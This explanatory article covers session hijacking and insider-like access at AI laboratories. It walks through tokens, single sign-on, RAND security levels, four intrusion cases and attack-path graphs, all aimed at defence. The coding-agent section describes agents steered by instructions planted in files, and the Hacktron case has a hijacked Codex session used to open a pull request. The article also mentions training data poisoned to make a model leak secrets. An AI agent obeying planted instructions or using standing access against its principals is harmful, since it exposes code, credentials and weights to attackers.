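# Protecting AI Research Systems from Hijacked Sessions and Insider-Like Access

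## What a login session is and what it opens in an AI laboratory

A login session is the period after login during which a service accepts requests from a user's software without asking the user to log in again. Nearly every service that people use at work relies on sessions so that users don't have to enter a password for each action. During the session, the user's software sends a secret that the service issued at login, usually a short string stored in the browser. Anyone who obtains that string, or takes control of the machine that holds it, can act as the user until the session ends, and the service sees requests that look like the employee's own.

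At a company that trains AI models, a hijacked session may belong to a developer, whose permissions can lead to source code, the training cluster (the networked accelerator chips, scheduler and storage on which models train) and stored model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model can do). RAND, a US policy research organisation, singled out the weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the computing time, the data and the algorithmic work. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model without restrictions or monitoring. An outsider who uses a real employee's identity and permissions has insider-like access, and getting it can take much less effort than getting hired.

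### One login, step by step

Suppose a developer opens the company's code repository in a browser at nine in the morning. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, draft guidance for US agencies and cloud providers, break the usual sequence into six steps:

1. The browser asks the repository for a page.
2. The repository redirects the browser to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who people are.
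3. The identity provider looks up what the repository requires of visitors and asks for it, here a password and a tap on a hardware security key.
4. The developer supplies both, and the identity provider issues a signed statement of who has logged in (an assertion or identity token).
5. The browser carries the statement to the repository, which checks the signature and applies its own access rules.
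6. The repository lets the developer in.

After step six, access depends on a different secret. The repository generates a random string and sends it to the browser in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each later request. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its chapter *Session Management* requires at least 64 bits in this secret. That allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, which makes guessing impractical. The problem is copying, because an ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it, and nothing in the string distinguishes the original from a copy. According to the chapter, cookies "are not authenticators" but short-term secrets that serve for the length of one session.

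The developer also works from the command line, where tools call services directly and may not use a browser. The tool holds an access token, which lets it act on the developer's behalf at a particular set of services. It often also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined a batch of stolen login data in August 2026 and found that most of the JSON web tokens, a common token format, lasted between a few minutes and an hour. Some JSON web tokens last for months or years.

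A one-hour lifetime limits an intruder who copies only the access token to perhaps an hour of use, but an intruder who also copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. NIST warns that both tokens can remain valid long after the session has ended and the user has left, and tells services not to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present.

How quickly a company can revoke a token depends on where the session record is stored. In a stateful design, the token is little more than a reference number that the service uses to look up the session on a central server, so deleting the record revokes the token. In a stateless design, the token contains the user's details and an expiry time under a signature, which the service checks without contacting a central server. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that stateless tokens handle heavy automated traffic better but are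 hard to revoke. If a company disables an account at noon, a token issued at 11:55 may still work at 12:30.

### Why multi-factor authentication does not help afterwards

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, happens once, when the developer taps the key in step four. It makes a stolen password far less useful, but the cookie and the tokens are issued after that check, and later requests rely on them alone. Replay is the use of a stolen token from a machine other than the one that first received it. An attacker who replays a cookie isn't asked for a password or a second factor, because the service treats the login as already complete. Okta describes a trade built on replay and supplied by infostealers (malware that copies browser secrets in bulk), and concludes that passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins do not stop an attacker from using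 a stolen session token.

Under NIST's rules, a session should inherit the assurance level of the login that started it. A session that began with a hardware key therefore counts as strong, and if its secret is an ordinary cookie, it still counts as strong when a thief uses that cookie in another browser. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, a guide to the previous edition of the rules, accordingly rates session hijacking as just as damaging as an authentication failure.

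In principle, a service could close the gap by asking for the password and the key on every request. NIST rejects this as impractical because people who must authenticate constantly find workarounds, such as having software remember the PIN, and then authenticating proves little. Services therefore keep using sessions, but they can require more than possession of the session token. Device binding, for example, makes the session depend on a private key that nobody can copy off the device.

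An attacker can also skip the login by forging the signed statement from step four. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount that the intruders in the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, did this to get past MFA. In another case, attackers used a stolen signing key to read government email and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. Both attacks targeted the issuer of the tokens rather than any one user's session, but they worked for the same reason session hijacking does, which is that the service checks the token and has no other contact with the person.

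### Single sign-on, API keys and service accounts

At ten o'clock the developer opens a dashboard of experiment results and gets in without typing anything. This is single sign-on (SSO), one login that many services accept. The identity provider still has its own session open with the browser, so it issues a new signed statement for the dashboard based on the nine o'clock login. The identity provider's cookie may well be the most valuable string on the laptop. Unlike the repository's cookie, which opens only the repository, it lets a thief start a new session at every service the developer is allowed to use, except any that require a new login.

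Under SSO, the identity provider and each service manage their sessions separately, as NIST points out, so ending one session leaves the others open. When the repository's session expires, the repository may send the browser back to the identity provider and receive a new statement without any action by the developer, which makes the expiry time a weaker limit than it appears.

An API key is a cruder credential, a string that identifies a caller to a service with no login step and often no expiry date. Developers paste keys into configuration files because that is the quickest way to get a tool running. Okta found keys that still worked among the stolen data it searched. In a note on identity for AI agents, NIST calls API keys and static bearer tokens "notorious for granting overly broad access". A key's owner can often cap its usage or restrict it to known network addresses, but someone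 has to set up those limits.

A service account is an identity for a program or job rather than a person. A training run that restarts automatically cannot tap a security key, so it logs in with a credential that it can present without human help. A developer who is allowed to start a job under a service account can still, in effect, read whatever that account can read, and the company's MFA policy covers the developer's login but not the service account's.

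### From the laptop to the weights

Laboratories set up their systems differently, but a simplified setup has five parts. The developer's laptop holds cookies, tokens, perhaps a few API keys and a working copy of the code. The code repository keeps the official copy and accepts changes. A build system turns the code into programs that the cluster can run, typically under a service account. The cluster scheduler assigns jobs to accelerators. The weight store holds the finished weights, the checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), and the keys and services that control who can read them.

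Code and know-how are easy to reach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper. These are on developers' hard drives, in documentation and in collaboration tools, and some fit into a few lines of code. An intruder who wants a training technique may therefore not need to go beyond a developer's laptop.

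Weights are less directly exposed, but a developer's session can reach them without read permission on the weight store. This happens if the scheduler accepts a job from the developer and runs it under a service account that can open checkpoints, or if a change to the training code can pass through the build system without anyone else reviewing it. Companies can easily create such a chain of permissions, or access path, without meaning to. These paths weaken two advantages for the defender. RAND put the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes in 2024 and expected it to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. It also observed that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the full file.

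RAND counted five environments where a company has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. A developer may have a legitimate reason to access several of them in a week.

### Four ways to misuse a developer's access

A defence that stops one kind of misuse can be useless against another, and much confusion about "session security" comes from treating different kinds of misuse as the same. Even the word "persistent" has different meanings in different cases.

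An intruder who replays a token has only a copy of the string, but that is enough to do whatever the token permits from anywhere in the world. Okta describes intruders using proxies to make their traffic appear to come from a plausible place. The copy does not let the intruder use a private key that stays on the laptop, get past a rule that admits only the company's own network addresses, or answer a new request for the security key. To keep access, the intruder repeatedly exchanges a refresh token or the identity provider's cookie for new access. If the company revokes those, the access ends, unless the intruder has already created a new API key.

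An on-device attacker controls software on the developer's own machine and uses the live session there, so the requests come from the expected laptop and address. If the session depends on a device key, the malware may be able to have that key sign requests just as the browser does, without copying it. NIST credits device-bound sessions with reducing "the risk of theft of session secrets", which is a narrower claim than preventing misuse, and this attacker can misuse a session without stealing its secrets. Malware cannot tap a security key, but it can wait until the developer does. The attacker's access persists as long as they control the device, so even if the company ends every session and changes the password, they will have a new session when the developer next logs in.

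A dishonest or coerced employee passes all of these checks because they test only for the right person on the right machine. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the routes to model weights. Such a person is limited by their own permissions, by logs that carry their real name, and by other people. Two-person approval, under which an action runs only after a second authorised person has approved that exact action, stops an insider who acts alone. An insider's access lasts as long as their employment, but some of the damage can continue afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate risk because they leave with what they know.

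Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code with access a developer has given them, create a new way to misuse a session. Someone who can steer the agent, for example by planting instructions in a file it will read, doesn't need the developer's token or laptop, because the agent already has a valid session and will run commands in it faster than the developer can follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies also worry that coding assistants with broad access to the codebase may reveal restricted material to colleagues who have no right to see it. The agent cannot exceed the access it has, and it cannot supply a human's fingerprint or tap a security key, so what it can be made to do depends heavily on what the developer has approved in advance. Persistence here comes from standing authorisation, meaning a token or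 an "always allow" setting that remains in force after the task that justified it.

### Secure against whom

How secure a laboratory is depends on the attacker and the attacker's budget, and much of this field now uses a scale from RAND to describe both attacks and defenses. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions unchanged in 2026.

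| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart them |
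| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, in standard operations | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The scale is based on expert judgement from interviews with about 30 specialists, not on measured break-in rates. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

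Hijacked sessions fit awkwardly into this scheme because it ranks attackers mostly by resources, and a stolen session can give an attacker with few resources an insider's access. RAND's OC2 hacker starts with no access to the organisation. Yet the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 judged exposed credentials and social engineering feasible even for OC1, and Okta found sellers giving away batches of stolen tokens as free samples. (Those tokens came from all sorts of infected machines, at least one of them infected through a pirated game, so they don't show how often laboratory laptops, which ought to be harder targets, are compromised.) SL2 does require hardware security keys, which protect the login. But its threat model leaves out insiders, an omission that RAND itself calls one of the biggest risks at that level, and an outsider with a developer's live session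 has an insider's permissions. The benchmark starts to address insiders at SL3, and RAND expects the same measures to reduce the risk from attackers who "masquerade as insiders" or get into employees' devices. A laboratory that has stopped at SL2 may therefore be poorly defended against an OC2 hacker with a working session cookie, even if it can stop that hacker at the login page.

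## Documented intrusions that began with a developer's access

### Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026

On July 25, 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, took over ChatGPT accounts that belonged to OpenAI employees without needing a password, a security key or anyone's laptop. Through one of the accounts they reached a private OpenAI code repository, a route that a malicious intruder could also have taken. They proposed a harmless change to the repository as proof, then stopped. They were looking for flaws to report, and had sent OpenAI their first report a few hours before they accessed the repository.

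The route began at OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on a third-party service called Discourse. Visitors could log in with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on, as with the experiment dashboard. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the researchers picked the forum because they suspected this login arrangement might lead to other OpenAI services. They used a flaw in the forum software to take control of the server, where they could access the tokens of people who had logged in.

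The rest of the route ran through trust relations that already existed:

1. ChatGPT accepted the tokens from the forum, and some of them belonged to OpenAI employees.
2. A ChatGPT account also opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
3. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub, the service that hosts the company's code, so Codex could work in private repositories on that employee's behalf.
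4. The researchers sent Codex a prompt, and Codex opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone else can accept or reject.

The failure was in the first step. A login service can give a forum a token that identifies the visitor and works only on that forum, but these tokens allowed much more. OpenAI had not publicly described the flaw when The Hacker News covered the case in September, but its fix gives a fair idea of the problem. The company told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Mint republished, that it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions.

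Hacktron says that Discourse was incidental, and that a break-in at any service using the OpenAI login, whether OpenAI's own or a third party's, would have given the same access. OpenAI's public statements don't contain enough detail to check this. If Hacktron is right, the security of an employee's access to the code depended on the security of every website where that employee used "Sign in with OpenAI".

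Stronger logins would not have helped, because once employees had logged in, the takeover required no further action from them. Tying ChatGPT sessions to employees' laptops might have helped, but only if the rule had also covered tokens that OpenAI issued to outside services.

#### Fourteen hours

The researchers started on the forum software on July 23 and had access to the repository less than 72 hours later. Hacktron gives the hours for July 25, in UTC:

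| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum's server |
| 08:00–10:00 | They file a report with OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 13:30–15:30 | They take over the employee's account, open the pull request, add both to the report and stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side, about 14 hours after the report |

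Fourteen hours is quick for a repair to a login system, but the intrusion took less time. The researchers went from the forum's server to the private repository in at most ten and a half hours, including a pause to write up their findings. They took over the employee's account at least three and a half hours after filing the first report, so OpenAI had a description of the problem in its queue while the tokens still worked.

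The researchers ended the intrusion themselves, and there is no sign that OpenAI noticed them before that. Hacktron then tried the same image-handling flaw on other companies, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the software that processed them. Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that detected the activity.

The sources disagree about when Discourse fixed the forum flaw. Discourse told the *Journal* that it fixed the flaw on July 25, the day it heard of the problem, while Hacktron says a fix was ready on Monday, July 27. The delay would have mattered less for OpenAI's employees, because the flaw only supplied the tokens, and OpenAI had blocked the use of those tokens to reach ChatGPT by the evening of July 25.

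OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, on September 1 according to The Hacker News. It commented that the payment was for the flaw on its own side, and that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing the Discourse-hosted forum. The exclusion is understandable because another company owns the forum's servers. But it would deter honest researchers, and not criminals, from testing a server whose tokens gave access to employee accounts.

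#### What the researchers read

Accounts differ on how much of OpenAI's code anyone saw. Hacktron writes that its researchers chose a pull request to prove their access "without actually accessing any internal code". The *Journal* reported, in a story carried by Mint, that they "could read files" in the repository with ChatGPT as their interface, and that they stopped once they realised they could access sensitive data. OpenAI checked the activity on GitHub afterwards and reported only "limited reads", which took in some code changes and some metadata from private repositories.

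I don't think these accounts contradict each other much.

"Could read" refers to what the access allowed, while Hacktron's account covers what its researchers chose to do with it. Codex has to read a repository before it can propose a change there, so GitHub's records would show some reads even if no one at Hacktron saw any code. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the code changes were the researchers' own or other people's. Either way, the amount read was small because the researchers held back. A defender has to plan for everything the employee's Codex connection could read.

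People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets. They do not think it contains model weights, and no one has reported that the researchers reached weights or a training cluster. Nobody found out whether they could have reached either from the repository. The pull request would only have added a line of text and a link to a documentation file, and the researchers say OpenAI did not accept it. Hacktron also points out that people connect Slack and email to the same accounts, but it did not try to use those connections.

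#### Reading is harder to limit than changing

An intruder who wanted to tamper with OpenAI's code would have had to do more than open a pull request, because a person or an automated system normally has to approve it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes the controls GitHub offers for this step. A company can require a review from the people responsible for the code, and it can block a change until automatic checks pass. These controls restrict changes to the code, but they don't limit what an account can see.

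GitHub lets a company restrict a connected app to certain repositories, give it read-only access, and rely on tokens that expire after an hour. But these permissions apply to a whole repository, so GitHub has no way to let an app read only some directories within it. The repository at OpenAI was a monorepo, which holds the code of many projects, so an app with read access could read all of them.

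Protections that stop an outsider from changing the code in a company's monorepo may not stop one from copying it. Copying alone can do an AI laboratory serious harm. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code with different security boundaries may not belong in the same monorepo. Splitting the code has a drawback, because developers and coding agents both work better when they can see across projects. An intruder also benefits from that visibility, and Avakian notes that an agent can find the important parts of a large codebase much faster than a person searching by hand.

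#### What the intrusion cost

Hacktron spent a few days of an AI agent's time and a few hours of its researchers' time on OpenAI. The wider project, which included attempts on other companies, took three people two months and less than $3,000 in AI usage. Excluding wages, that is within the $10,000 RAND allows an OC2 attacker, although RAND had a lone hacker in mind rather than three specialists working for two months.

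Much of the skill came from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed over several sessions to produce a reliable attack on the forum software, but Claude Opus 5 produced one within hours of its release on July 24. Hacktron says skilled human guidance remained important. The researchers had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reserves for qualified security practitioners, but the security firm ThreatDown told the *Journal* that criminals can buy illicit access to accounts of this kind for as little as $800. Vetting users therefore makes this help more expensive for criminals but does not prevent them from getting it.

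OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to defence after this intrusion and the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had carried out. He said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI, spring 2026

Ten weeks before Hacktron's research, OpenAI disclosed a real attack that reached its code through employees' laptops. Developers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package can run with all the permissions of the developer who installs it, so anyone who slips malware into a popular package can get it onto many developers' machines at once, without knowing who they are.

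Attackers compromised TanStack, a common open-source JavaScript library, as part of a broader campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on May 13, the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. It then accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, searched for credentials and sent some of them out. OpenAI describes the stolen material as "limited" and found that the malware took no other information or code. It also found no sign that anyone had used the credentials afterwards, and no effect on user data or production systems.

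This was an on-device attack at OpenAI. The malware collected credentials from any device it infected and, as far as the published facts show, was not aimed at AI in particular.

The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, which let a phone or computer confirm who made an app. The statement's main text lists iOS, macOS and Windows, and its Q&A adds Android. The two employees presumably needed to read the repositories for their work, but they are much less likely to have needed to sign software in OpenAI's name. Anyone who could read the repositories had at least part of the means to do so, which an audit would have missed if it recorded the employees' permission as "read access to source code".

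OpenAI lists its response in this order:

1. It isolated the affected machines and identities.
2. It revoked user sessions.
3. It replaced all credentials in the affected repositories.
4. It temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy code.
5. It examined how users and credentials had been behaving.

The statement doesn't include times, so outsiders can't tell how long each step took or how long the malware had been active. The order of the steps makes sense, because if OpenAI had replaced the credentials while the malware was still running in a live session, the malware could have read the new ones. Revoking sessions before isolating the machines would also have achieved little.

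OpenAI planned to wait until June 12, a month after the announcement, to fully revoke the old macOS certificate, because revoking it immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged to stop new notarisations with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check on Mac software, and macOS blocks an app without it unless the user overrides the warning. OpenAI also reviewed earlier notarisations and found no unexpected ones. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

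OpenAI writes that it had already sped up several protections after another supply-chain incident earlier that spring, which involved Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It says it tightened its handling of sensitive credentials in its build pipeline, installed software to check where new packages come from, and changed the settings of its package managers. One of those settings, `minimumReleaseAge`, makes a package manager refuse any version released too recently. Other people often discover poisoned versions soon after release, so a short wait avoids many of them.

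OpenAI was introducing the protections in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. The company says the settings would have prevented the download. That is its own assessment, but it is plausible because the malicious version was new and the setting is meant to reject new versions. The case also shows how average coverage can mislead, since a company that has protected 95 per cent of its laptops can still be reached through the other 5 per cent when an attack spreads through a popular package.

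Attackers have also targeted the credentials that coding agents use. On June 1, 2026, The Hacker News reported that an npm package called codexui-android, which offers a remote web interface for Codex, had been sending its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker's server for a month. The package had more than 29,000 downloads a week. It worked as advertised, and its public source code on GitHub was clean. The report names no AI laboratory among the victims, but if a developer had connected Codex to a private repository, a stolen token could give an attacker much the same position that Hacktron reached through the forum.

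### CircleCI, December 2022

The breach at CircleCI is a clear example of an intruder replaying a session after the employee had passed every login check, though it is older and had nothing to do with AI. CircleCI runs build systems for other software companies, and its servers hold the credentials that its customers' builds need. Its chief technology officer, Rob Zuber, described the breach in an incident report on January 13, 2023.

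On December 16, 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The malware stole the cookie for an SSO session that the engineer had opened using two-factor authentication, which let the intruder impersonate the engineer from another location.

The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could create them too. With that access, the intruder copied customers' tokens, keys and other settings from some of CircleCI's databases. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running process. Encrypting stored data, including model weights, protects it from someone who steals the disk but does much less against someone who can get into the systems that decrypt it for daily use.

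CircleCI traced the intruder's first exploration of its systems to December 19 and the last recorded activity to December 22. It began investigating only on December 29, when a customer reported suspicious activity on GitHub. On January 4, almost two weeks after the last recorded activity, it told all customers to replace every secret they had stored with the company. The warning came too late to prevent the theft, but it could still limit the use of the stolen credentials. When Zuber published the report, fewer than five customers had told CircleCI that the theft had led to break-ins at other services.

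Device binding would have made the copied cookie useless on the intruder's machine, but an intruder working through the laptop could still have requested production tokens. CircleCI addressed that second problem by cutting the number of employees with production access and adding further authentication for those who kept it. Later in 2023, intruders used stolen session tokens against Okta's customers after a breach of its support system.

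### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential material about the computing systems on which the company trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice, he used his own access, not a hijacked session, to copy more than two thousand pages of this material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

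Prosecutors said that he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work. He was also secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

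Google discovered the older uploads at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after the first. By then Ding had resigned, and Google had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

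Checks on logins and devices would not have caught Ding, because he was using his own account on a laptop Google had issued. An outsider who replays a cookie has to connect from an unfamiliar machine, which defenders can look for. The unusual part of Ding's activity was what he did with the data after opening it. Limits on what one engineer can read and where company data can go would have applied to both him and the CircleCI intruder.

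### The cases compared

The last column is partly a judgement. OpenAI names the missing package setting in the TanStack case, and it narrowed the forum tokens after Hacktron's report. The other entries are untested inferences from the published facts.

| Case | Entry point | Access inherited | Furthest system reached | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 (research) | Server of a third-party help forum | An employee's ChatGPT account, with Codex connected to GitHub | Private monorepo; no report of weights or clusters | Forum tokens that work only on the forum |
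| TanStack at OpenAI, disclosed May 2026 | Poisoned package on two employee devices | The two employees' access to code repositories | Credentials in some of those repositories, which also held signing certificates | A minimum age for new packages, on every device; signing keys kept out of repositories |
| CircleCI, December 2022 | Malware on an engineer's laptop | An SSO session that had already passed a second factor | Production databases with customers' credentials, and encryption keys | A session tied to the laptop, plus a new proof of identity before anyone creates a production token |
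| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | None needed; he was an employee | His own permissions | Confidential files on AI chips and supercomputer software | Narrower read access, and alerts on uploads to personal accounts |

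## Finding out which accounts can reach clusters and weights

The CircleCI intruder got into production because the engineer's account could create production tokens, and the malware at OpenAI got into repositories with signing certificates because two developers could read them. A company can look for such routes before an intruder does, by drawing its permissions as a graph. Every person, machine, account and asset becomes a point, and every permission becomes an arrow. The work is a loop:

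1. List the assets worth protecting, the identities (people, groups, service accounts, coding agents) and the credentials stored on laptops, in repositories and in the build system.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever someone who controls A can use or take over B.
3. For each asset, follow the arrows backwards and collect every person they lead to.
4. Remove arrows that nobody needs, starting with those that put the most people within reach.
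5. Repeat, because new permissions keep appearing.

Step three produces, for an asset *a*, the set

R(*a*) = { people *p* : some chain of arrows leads from *p* to *a* }

and the number to watch is the size of R(*a*). Computing it is easy, since the search has to visit each arrow only once, and a computer can do that quickly even with millions of arrows. Steps two and four are the hard ones. Many of the arrows are missing from every permission list, and the company can't remove an arrow that someone needs for their work.

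### Sorting assets by what their loss would cost

Losses differ most in whether the company can undo them, since it can replace a stolen key but can't recall a copied weight file. They also differ in what the thief gets. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training technique gives them nothing to run. The technique can still improve every model they train afterwards if they have the computing power, data and engineers. If they don't, they may be able to sell it to someone who does.

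A laboratory could sort its assets along these lines:

| Asset | What a thief gains | Can the company undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and late checkpoints | A model to run at once, and some clues to how the company built it | No |
| Training code, recipes, experiment results | Better models later | No, though the advantage fades as others make the same discoveries |
| Identity provider, build system, cluster scheduler | Whatever these systems control | Only if it notices before the intruder uses them |
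| API keys, service-account credentials, signing keys | Whatever each one opens | It can stop further use by replacing them, but cannot recover what the intruder copied |

The systems in the third row hold little that anyone would buy, but they belong in the same class as the weights if they control access to them. Microsoft applies a similar rule, the "clean source principle", to Active Directory, which most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Under this principle, everything an asset depends on must be as trustworthy as the asset itself.

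Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), describes the tier model that Microsoft recommends. Each account or machine belongs to exactly one tier, with the most powerful in Tier 0. An account may control things in its own tier and below, but never above. Higher-tier credentials must also never end up on a lower-tier machine. If an administrator of the weight store logs in to an ordinary developer workstation, nobody's permissions change, but malware on that workstation may be able to steal the administrator's credentials.

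### Why know-how spreads further than weights

From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires weights to be kept on servers, not laptops. This removes whole categories of attack on laptops and gives the graph a small number of known destinations.

A company can't set such a rule for its algorithmic insights, because researchers need them for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find copies in notebooks, chat logs, email attachments, abandoned code branches and drafts of conference papers. They see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

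Their report lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. It takes 38 of them from RAND's 2024 work on weights and adds six:

- training data poisoned so that a model later leaks insights
- former employees
- conversations designed to draw information out of someone
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside the building
- looking over someone's shoulder

The last five need no access to the company's computers, so even a perfect map of permissions would not include them. The feasibility ratings come from 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Most were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research.

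The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the insights so that few people or machines hold them all. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the attacker classes OC1 to OC5. ISL1 adds only a few basic measures to those for weights. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company's access system enforces named compartments with membership lists. At ISL4, cryptography separates the compartments, and the operating system stops even privileged users in one compartment from reading files in another. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, a severe restriction in a field where researchers often need to combine ideas. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. On the higher levels, they argued mostly about whether the protection justified the lost productivity.

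A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. Either way, a compartment amounts to a claim that no chain of arrows in the graph leads into it from anyone who isn't on its list, and the company can test that claim.

### Links that permission lists leave out

An ordinary access review checks who may use each resource and whether they still should. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) calls the underlying map an access graph and contrasts it with an attack graph, which also has arrows from one identity to another. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in the distinction because it makes BloodHound, the best-known tool for drawing attack graphs, and sells a commercial version.

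Its best example involves ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual machines on one server. Microsoft disclosed in July 2024 that ESXi servers connected to Active Directory gave full administrative rights to any group called "ESX Admins", whoever had created it. A review of the group might find only a few administrators, but in several real networks SpecterOps found chains of permissions leading to it from "Authenticated Users", a group so broad that thousands of people could reach the servers.

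In an AI laboratory, the most important indirect link is probably between the people who are allowed to submit cluster jobs and the service account that runs those jobs. Cloud services have the same pattern. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) simulates a company on Amazon's cloud with 250 users and 45 roles. A user who is allowed to start servers and assign roles to them can start a server whose role is stronger than the user's own. A reviewer who looked at the two permissions separately could easily approve both.

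The build system creates a similar link. It often reads its instructions from a file in the code repository, so anyone who can change that file without review can run commands under the build system's account.

A shared notebook is a document containing runnable code. If an intruder edits one and a colleague with access to checkpoints runs it, the intruder's code runs with the colleague's permissions. The map therefore needs an arrow from everyone who can edit a notebook to everyone who runs it. It also needs arrows from the administrators of the notebook server to the people logged in there, because control of a machine often gives control of the sessions open on it. This is one of the most common steps in SpecterOps' attack graphs.

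Anyone who can read a repository can also use any unprotected secrets in it. According to RAND's 2024 report, 5.5 of every 1,000 GitHub commits (saved changes) contained such secrets. For each secret, the access graph needs an arrow from every account that can read the repository to whatever the secret opens. Connected coding agents need arrows too, because Hacktron's route from a ChatGPT account to OpenAI's code went through one.

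Finally, an identity provider administrator who can reset passwords, register a new security key or edit groups can gain almost anyone's access, and so belongs in R(*a*) for nearly every asset. Accounts that copy data between two identity systems can be just as powerful. A separate SpecterOps white paper (2025) describes how the intruders known as Storm-0501 gained top-level rights in a company's own directory. They then crossed into the company's cloud identity provider, Microsoft Entra ID, by exploiting weaknesses in the MFA policies and in the accounts that synchronised the two systems.

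### An invented example: 30 readers and 400 submitters

Imagine a laboratory whose checkpoint store has a list of 30 people who may read it. Separately, 400 people may submit jobs to the cluster. Every job runs under the same service account, which can read all checkpoints so that interrupted training runs can resume. (The laboratory and its numbers are invented.)

```
30 readers ------------------------------> checkpoints
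400 submitters ---> service account -----> checkpoints
```

A submitter who isn't on the list can still read a checkpoint by submitting a job that reads it. The effective number of readers is therefore between 400, if all 30 readers can also submit jobs, and 430, if none of them can.

| Change | People on the store's list | People who can reach the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 400 to 430 |
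| Cut the list to 10 readers | 10 | 400 to 410 |
| Halve the number of submitters | 30 | 200 to 230 |
| Reserve the service account for jobs from the 30 readers, and run all other jobs under an account that cannot read these checkpoints | 30 | 30 |

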